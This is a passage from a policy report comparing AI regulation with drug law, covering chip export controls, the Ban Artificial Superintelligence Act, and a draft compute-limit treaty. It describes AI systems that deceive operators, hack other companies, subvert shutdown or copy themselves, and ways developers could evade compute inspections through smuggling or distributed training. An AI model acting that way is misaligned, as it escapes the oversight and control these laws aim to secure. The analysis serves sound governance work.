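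Whether to restrict DUV sales is a closer question. The same forecast puts commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s, and production plans reported a month later suggest they could arrive a little sooner. But the Yuliangsheng machine uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses come from old ASML machines, China can build only as many copies as it has lenses to reuse. Allowing DUV sales would deprive Chinese toolmakers of customers, but it would also give Chinese chipmakers more capacity to make AI chips now. A government mainly concerned about AI in the next few years should probably restrict sales and accept the risk that China replaces the imported machines sooner.

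### Why machines are easier to control

An EUV machine is easier to control than drug ingredients or finished chips. Only a handful of companies can use one, so ASML, the maker, knows each of its customers. The machine is far too large to pass through customs as something else, and it stops being useful without ASML's parts and engineers. A chip can change hands several times after its first sale, and Nvidia may not know who is using it. A drug maker can store ephedrine in an ordinary drum and use it without the manufacturer's help. The EUV industry is also already confined to one country, whereas the drafters of the 1961 drug convention failed to confine opium exports to seven.

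Because these machines need servicing, governments also have some power over those they have already allowed. The MATCH Act, one of the bills that Congress may add to its defence legislation, would target both sales of immersion DUV machines to China and support for those already there. But stopping service doesn't recover the chips that a factory has already made. Regulators also can't use machine controls to tell a licensed training run from an unlicensed one. The controls would help enforce a training ban by keeping the number of advanced chip factories small enough for inspectors to monitor, but regulators would still have to track the chips.

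### What would weaken the chokepoint

A second supplier of EUV machines would weaken control the most, even if its machines were slower and less reliable than ASML's. A Chinese supplier could equip factories outside any licensing agreement and eventually export to other countries. The existing chokepoints depend on several governments. The Netherlands controls EUV exports, Taiwan is home to TSMC, South Korea has two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Japan makes lithography parts and other factory equipment. If South Korea dropped its restrictions, Huawei could increase production almost immediately, because memory is what limits its output most. If the Netherlands dropped its restrictions, the effect would take longer, since new EUV factories take years to build, but China could then make much denser chips.

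Relations with the Netherlands are already strained. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls or face unilateral American restrictions on their equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters as reporting that the Netherlands would consider countermeasures with the European Union if the bill became law. The Dutch object to American jurisdiction over their exports and have not threatened to lift the EUV ban. But the committee's sales figures show how much equipment Chinese companies can buy when allied rules differ, so the United States could lose more from a break with the Netherlands than it would gain from stricter limits on DUV.

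## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and other attempts to define the offence

Export controls apply to chips and machines whose performance an official can measure. A ban on dangerous AI systems needs a definition that is about as easy to apply, because prosecutors would have to prove that a particular system meets it. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. But Casar has cited it as the model for a narrower ban he wants the next Congress to pass, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has the same aim.

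### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

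The first definition seems to have become narrower during drafting. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That might have covered a product already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the sponsors' announcement, and that the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning.

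Even under the narrower version, a court would have to decide whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or of the best specialist. Suppose a model outperforms the average adult at 80 tasks out of 100 but the best specialist at only 30. It would count as superintelligent only by the first comparison. The answer also depends on who chooses the 100 tasks.

A second ban covers much more. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and the ban on deployment includes use inside the company that built it. ("Precursor" here means a warning sign, not an ingredient as in drug law.) Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between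 them identify five of the six:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

The remaining banned ability is probably subverting shutdown commands. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave that as its example in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release issued before the bill.

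Neither the sponsors nor the press coverage mentions self-replication as a listed trait. The bill might still apply to many self-replicating systems, since a model that breaks into a server to install a copy of itself can hack. A model that openly rented the server with money in its account might show none of the five known traits. Prosecutors could argue that self-replication "could lead to" superintelligence, but a defendant would reply that Congress listed six traits and left self-replication out.

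### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could do this in about a month, and 1,000 could do it in nine or ten months. The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on the president and the Senate as much as on safety. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by hiring people who would write weak rules.

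After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor the most capable systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on treaties to ban superintelligence abroad.

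People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but it is also the usual federal maximum for selling a small quantity of a Schedule I or II drug when nobody dies. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Officials may hesitate to use such a severe penalty. The DEA took years to close individual pharmacies, and dissolving a company whose models hospitals and banks use would do far more damage than closing a pharmacy.

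### A list of molecules or a test of resemblance

Drug law defines its offences in two ways. One is a schedule that names molecules. A police chemist can separate the substances in a seized powder, measure them and compare the results with a reference sample. Another laboratory should get the same answer. Neither needs to decide whether the powder is dangerous, because officials decided that when they listed the drug.

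The other way is the Analogue Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to cover analogues, or unlisted relatives of listed drugs. Prosecutors must show that a substance is "substantially similar" in chemical structure to a Schedule I or II drug. Most courts also require proof either that its effect is substantially similar to or greater than the listed drug's, or that the seller claimed or intended it to be. The substance must also be meant for human consumption, which is why sellers print "not for human consumption" on packets of stimulants.

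Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. Two molecules can have similar structures but behave differently in the body, and an expert can emphasise either the shared core or the atoms that differ. Under the American constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors too much freedom to decide. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado ruled that the Analogue Act was too vague to apply to the drug alphaethyltryptamine. The government's chemists had disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough to that of a listed drug. Other courts have generally upheld the Act, but a seller may still not know whether a new molecule is legal until a jury has heard the experts.

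The Supreme Court took up part of the problem in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants known as "bath salts", and argued that he had not known the law covered them. The Court ruled that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show either that he knew the law controlled it, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he thought it was legal. The Court added that this requirement reduces the danger of a vague law by protecting people who make an honest mistake about what they are selling. But it did not explain how closely a substance must resemble a controlled drug to count as "substantially similar".

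The AI bill has elements of both models. Its threshold of 10^25 operations resembles a schedule, because an inspector with access to a company's records could calculate whether a training run exceeded it. Its list of precursor traits has the form of a schedule but works more like the Analogue Act, because experts could argue over "greatly accelerate" just as they do over "substantially similar". The bill is vaguer than the Analogue Act in one respect. Under the Act, experts compare a new molecule with a known drug, but to decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, they would have to predict how a technology will develop towards something nobody has seen.

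Models are also harder to test than drugs. A model's measured abilities depend on the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. It may fail a hacking test and later pass with better software around it, even though its weights haven't changed. A negative result therefore shows only that one set of testers did not find the ability. Positive results can be wrong too, and since one trait is enough for a violation, each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of six tests wrongly flagged a harmless system 5 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent.

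The recklessness standard makes the vagueness more serious. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it without good reason. A developer could therefore go to prison without knowing that a system had a forbidden trait. This removes some of the protection that the Supreme Court relied on in *McFadden*.

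But a knowledge requirement would let companies protect themselves by not testing their models. McKesson's file on the Kermit pharmacy contained a single document, and a law that punished only actual knowledge would have rewarded the company for keeping so few records. A reasonable compromise would be to keep recklessness as the standard for companies that skip required tests or ignore the results, and to require knowledge for everyone else. If recklessness were enough for everyone, the ban on possession could put a student who has downloaded an open-weight model at risk of prosecution.

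### The objection that it outlaws existing systems

Del Schlangen's main argument in Reason is that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. He relies on the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. If the sponsors are right about current models, the leading AI companies would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect.

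Some independent evidence on the research trait comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Schlangen cites its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. He thinks the word "automate" leaves less room for doubt, though a court would still have to decide how much of the research process a system must take over.

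The trait concerning deception may be even broader. Nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a ban on the *capacity* to deceive would cover almost all of them. Congress presumably had in mind systems that mislead their operators to pursue some other goal, such as a model that hides its actions from its testers. A narrower definition could refer to that conduct. Similarly, "modify its own functions" could mean rewriting the weights or saving a note that changes how an assistant answers later.

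Another objection is that the bill defines the offence by its result. A chemist who sets out to make a fentanyl analogue knows roughly what molecule the process will produce. AI developers are much less certain what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and users sometimes discover abilities months later. A company might comply with every rule during training and find afterwards that it possesses an illegal system. If it then faced prosecution for possession, it would have a strong reason not to report what it had found.

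The sponsors might accept much of Schlangen's description, since they cite the abilities of current models as a reason to act. In the weeks before the announcement, three AI companies had acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for the available safeguards. On this view, the bill only makes the companies keep their promise. This is a fair answer to a company that says stopping is unthinkable, but it doesn't help determine which systems the ban should cover.

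Casar has also tried to reassure people who use AI for other purposes, telling reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and speaking hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". The pause has a compute threshold, so his assurance holds there. It is harder to reconcile with the trait ban, which, as Reason describes it, applies to any system showing a listed trait. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair some systems rather than destroy them. If so, the law should give a company that reports a forbidden trait time to remove it, and protect the company from prosecution during that time.

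The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* contains the best defence of the vague wording. It attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the argument that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late. The Analogue Act supports the first point, since courts have applied its phrase "substantially similar" for forty years. The second point is a reason to set a limit well below superintelligence, but that limit need not be vague. A precise limit set early would probably be easier to enforce than a vague one.

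Some people who share the sponsors' concern want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach is necessary". Casar himself now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A bill banning one activity would be easier to draft well than one banning six. But the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so he would still have to do most of the drafting.

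### Wording a ban on self-replication

Experts have proposed more direct wording on self-replication. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of its red lines was that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A larger group repeated the idea in the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Both are statements of principle with no legal force.

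A legislator who wanted to turn the Beijing wording into a criminal offence would have to settle at least three points.

The first question is whether to forbid the ability to self-replicate or the act. A ban on systems "able to copy" themselves would cover one that has never done so, and enforcing it would raise all the difficulties of testing again. An offence based on the act is easier to prove, since investigators can look for a second working copy, but it applies only after that copy exists. Drug law punishes manufacture and also controls the equipment and chemicals needed for it. An AI law could similarly punish unauthorised copying while requiring developers to test for the ability and restrict systems that have it.

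A ban on self-replication would also need to define "copy". Cloud companies routinely run the same model on thousands of machines, and their software starts more copies when demand rises, without a human approving each one. An AI agent may also start another session of its own model through a paid service, without moving any weights. A workable rule might therefore cover only copies running on machines that the people authorised to operate the system don't control. It should probably also cover a system that installs a different model to carry on its work, since the result could be just as hard to stop.

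Under the Beijing wording, a criminal who tells an AI system to spread across other people's computers has arguably given explicit human approval. A law would therefore have to require approval from someone entitled to give it, such as the owner of each machine and the licensed operator of the model. It would also have to specify whether a general instruction, such as "keep this service running", authorises copies that the user never thought about.

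A recital in the European Union's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that deserve attention. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create offences, so the Act does not make self-replication illegal in itself. It treats self-replication as something developers should consider when they assess a model's risks.

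### Licences, tests and duties

A licensing law lets prosecutors avoid many of these arguments, because they only have to show that a company did something that requires a licence without having one. The closed distribution system for drugs works this way, and the AI bill's charter would be much the same. The government could also review a training plan before the company built anything, which partly answers the objection about unpredictable results.

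*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposes separate licences for training powerful models, operating large computing facilities, and applications that extend a licensed model's abilities. Licensing the computing companies makes sense, because an unlicensed developer would have to find one willing to break the law or own the machines itself. But in the opioid case, each licensed company blamed decisions made by others. An AI law should give each licensee its own duty to investigate, so that a cloud company can't excuse itself by producing a customer's training licence.

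The EU's AI Act, which is already law, imposes duties on providers of AI models but doesn't require a licence to train or release one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the figure at which the American bill would impose a pause. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

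A fine of that size could deter a large company. For McKesson in 2008 it would have been about $3 billion, more than 200 times what the company paid to settle that year. But most of the European duties concern models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has less power over a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. The American bill is stronger here because it bans internal deployment. That matters for self-replication, since a model can escape from a laboratory before anyone has sold it.

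Congress also has less drastic bills before it. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and companies could not deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) puts the fine at at least $1 million a day. For a company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, the minimum fine would be 1 percent of its daily revenue, and it might well decide to pay. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plans, would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

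Sanders has also tried to stop the construction of new AI data centres, which is much easier to see. In March 2026 he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate that would ban it until Congress passes safety laws. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each large AI data centre and could inspect sites and subpoena records to check the figures. The United States would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to stop construction from moving abroad.

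Halting data centre construction would be the easiest of the American proposals to enforce within the United States, because an inspector can recognise a building site without an expert's help. It would also be the least precise, because it would block a data centre meant for medical research along with one meant for a dangerous training run, and companies could go on training in the centres they already have.

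| Measure | Legal status | What it applies to | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Testing and reporting duties, fines, withdrawal from the market |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, six traits, and training at or above 10^25 operations | Ban, pause, then charters |
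| Data centre moratorium | US bill, March 2026 | New or upgraded large AI data centres | Halt to construction |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | US bill, September 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | Federal testing before deployment |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | US bill, September 2026 | Use of AI agents | Voluntary guidelines |
| ControlAI's licences | Campaign proposal | Training, large computing facilities and applications | Permission in advance |
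| Beijing red lines | Expert statement | Self-replication and other dangerous abilities | None in law |

Drug law also suggests a way to keep a definition precise and up to date. China's class-wide ban on fentanyl variants covers new molecules without leaving experts to argue about whether they resemble banned ones. American officials can also place a new drug in Schedule I for up to three years while they decide whether to keep it there. An AI department could similarly publish a list of tests, with the conditions and score that would make a system illegal to deploy, and add to it quickly when researchers found a new danger. Companies would try to train models that scored just below the limit, as chemists design molecules just outside a schedule. But a developer would know what the law required before the trial began, and a court could check the test results.

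## A draft treaty limiting training compute: detection, evasion and tolerable leakage

A limit on training compute avoids most arguments about which AI systems are dangerous. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty built around such a limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. They think learning how could take decades, and they accept that no government is ready to sign.

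### What the draft would forbid

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could not train one further with more than 10^23 operations. The coalition could grant exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

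This is a low limit, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act and the American superintelligence bill. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, including DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model that used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to allow for improvements in training methods.

The draft would also require any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few individuals. By comparison, the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 750 H100s.

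Much of the draft treaty resembles the closed distribution system for drugs. Governments would register their clusters, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

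Inspectors would start with the largest clusters and work down. The table shows the draft's deadlines, its ratings of three methods for international inspectors, and how long each cluster would need to break the ban. The times assume, as before, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for finding the cluster | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Inspections |
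|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Some use | Not listed | Very useful |
| 100 | 9½ months | Day 100 | Not listed | Not listed | Very useful |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 | Not listed | Not listed | Some use |

Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50 percent utilization, which cuts each time by a factor of about 2.5. By their figures, a banned run would take 12 days on 1,000 chips, 117 days on 100 chips and two years on 16 chips. Each deadline therefore falls close to when a cluster of that size could finish the run, leaving inspectors very little room for delay.

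Sales records from chip and server makers would be the best evidence of most clusters. Governments could also pay owners to hand over chips, run sting operations against smugglers and reward informants. Inspectors could look for secret state projects by visiting every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those parts could expose a hidden data centre.

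New chips would be easier to follow because so few factories make them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. The draft suggests cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

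The slow-cable idea may not work for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that large-scale training is now possible with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites. Security features inside the chips might eventually work better, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop.

The draft does deal with one failure of the opioid system. The DEA held the figures for the pharmacy in Kermit for years without acting on them. Under the treaty, the American and Chinese governments would both receive all inspection data, and each would have a strong reason to look for violations by the other.

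### How much leakage is too much?

The rule on cluster size works well against a single small group of chips. Sixteen chips at 40 percent use perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 operations.

Smuggling on the present scale would be a much bigger problem. Suppose inspectors found 99 percent of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate, and one developer gathered the rest. Those 6,600 chips, running at 2.64 × 10^18 operations a second, could perform 10^24 operations in about four days and 10^26 in about 14 months. Even 80 chips, roughly one in 8,000 of those smuggled, could perform 10^24 operations in a year.

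Keeping out 99 percent of cocaine would be an extraordinary success for a drug agency, but a training ban with the same rate could fail completely, because a developer needs to finish only one prohibited run and can then copy the model.

The same difference appears if there are several secret projects. Suppose there are ten, and inspectors have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one before it finishes. If the outcomes are independent, inspectors have about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of stopping all ten. They would need a 99 percent chance of stopping each project to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all.

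These examples make the draft look weaker than it is. The smuggled chips belong to many buyers, and a treaty that China had signed would oblige its government to help find them. Passing 10^24 operations would also not be a catastrophe in itself, since dozens of models have already done it. How much leakage the treaty could tolerate depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. Inspectors would have 14 months to find the 6,600 chips if it needs 10^26 operations, and about six weeks if it needs 10^25.

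### Is a cluster easier to find than a drug laboratory?

Supporters of compute limits can reply that large clusters are much easier to spot than drug laboratories. A methamphetamine laboratory fits in a kitchen, but a hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling and need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images.

This is a good reply for the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters below 100 could be quite difficult.

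The 6,600 chips in the example fall in between. They would draw about 4.6 megawatts, plus cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so such a cluster could fit inside an ordinary commercial site. The paper therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of the buildings. Tracking chips would require very accurate records. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, or about 6,600 every seven hours.

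Inspectors would also have less time to detect an illegal training run than police have to find a drug laboratory. The laboratory has to keep producing to keep making money, whereas a training run just above the limit could be over within a week. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the developer earlier, while he was buying chips and preparing the site.

### Training spread over many sites

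A developer could also divide the work between many small clusters, each too small to require registration, much like the "smurfing" of cold medicine. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two versions that policy debates often confuse. A developer may use several clusters, which is distributed training, or members of a community may contribute their own machines, which is decentralised training. Decentralised training would leave no single operator that a government could order to stop.

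Until recently, splitting a training run across sites was impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and send less data each time it shares results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies the largest published run of this kind as one that trained a model with about 73 billion weights. It used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a little under half the draft's limit and about one two-hundredth of 10^26.

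Nobody has therefore publicly shown that such methods can break the proposed ban, but a run slightly more than twice as large would do so. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using unregistered clusters. The simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about runs above 10^26. The conclusion is more secure near the draft's limit, where the extrapolation is short.

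Rahman also rates the possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
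| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Spreading training over many sites would hide it from satellites and electricity meters, but it would leave other evidence. More sites would need more workers to install and maintain the machines, any of whom might report the project. Distributed training is also less efficient, so the developer would have to buy more chips. The draft's definition of a cluster already counts memory as well as speed, as Rahman recommends, and this would force a developer to use more sites.

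Most of these measures depend on knowing who has the chips. Location checks can't easily be added to many chips already in use, and a registry would miss chips that smugglers hid before it began. Kryś and colleagues therefore still see a role for export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more sceptical view, that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing. It also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. This seems plausible for a state project, but a private company would find it much harder to buy thousands of chips and hire the necessary staff without anyone noticing.

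### Efficiency as the counterpart of potency

A fixed limit on compute also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast this happens. They used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family shared a training method but used different amounts of compute, so the differences between them show how much compute alone adds.

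In their model, capability equals *k* times the natural logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of methods. They estimate *k* at 0.168 and find that better methods added 0.297 points a year among leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year.

At that rate, a threshold of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 in about 2.6 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 6) to keep the same capability out of reach. Training that now requires only approval would then be illegal. The limit of 16 H100s per unregistered cluster would also have to fall, dropping below a single chip in about a year and a half.

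The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates for the three families range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. A threefold gain would give governments 4.2 years before the threshold had to reach 10^22, and a twofold gain would give them 6.6.

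The efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: a new model design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from companies using more compute, and a treaty that kept training runs small would also slow efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

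If training methods become six times as efficient each year, they improve about fiftyfold in 2.2 years, which is also the difference in potency between heroin and fentanyl. As the iron law of prohibition would predict, a limit on compute would give developers a reason to find methods that need less of it. But a developer can use a better method on chips he already has, whereas a trafficker has to obtain and smuggle the stronger drug. After 2.6 years at that rate, the 6,600 hidden chips could produce in four days a model that would take them 14 months today.

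Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Senator Hawley's bill, with its threshold of 10^26, would miss them. The draft treaty might still catch them, since a model could use far less than 10^26 and remain well above 10^24. Kaplan also reports that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so inspectors would need the company's own records.

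Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a ban on large runs would deny developers one way to improve their models.

A different measure might avoid the problem of a falling threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would not have to change as training methods improved, because models trained with better methods would reach it sooner.

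Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. An inspector also can't measure the loss of a model he doesn't know exists. Loss could therefore help companies that want to cooperate, but a treaty would still need chip controls for those that don't.

### The case for restricting research

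Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty has to slow improvements in training methods as well as limit compute. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A single advance could also make the treaty's thresholds obsolete with little warning. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own.

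The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on distributed training and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call the restriction regrettable but necessary. American law provides a precedent by treating information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it.

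*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check compliance. Early research is hard to check because it needs little equipment. About half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are useful.

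Enforcers would also have few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. Most would probably stop if their work became a crime, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

Even the upper end of that range would make a large difference. Suppose the yearly gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls in proportion to effort. With a tenth of the effort, a sixfold annual gain becomes 6^0.1, or about 1.2, and the threshold would take 26 years instead of 2.6 to fall to 10^22. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers who continued would concentrate on the most promising ideas.

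Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a secret project will need chips but few human experts. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously speed up research enough to require close monitoring of inference. That judgement already looks dated, since METR has attributed much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. A treaty signed now would probably need to monitor how people use existing models, which is more intrusive than monitoring training and requires finding much smaller clusters.

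Scher thinks informants and ordinary intelligence work would be most effective against secret projects. An American programme that rewards people for reporting securities fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and could serve as a model. Known AI companies could submit to automated checks of their code, and inspectors could examine any training run on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. These inspections would stop a developer from using the results of secret research in a large declared data centre, but would not stop the research itself. Secret data centres remain the hardest problem on Scher's list, as they are for the limit on compute.

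### Trust, surveillance and cost

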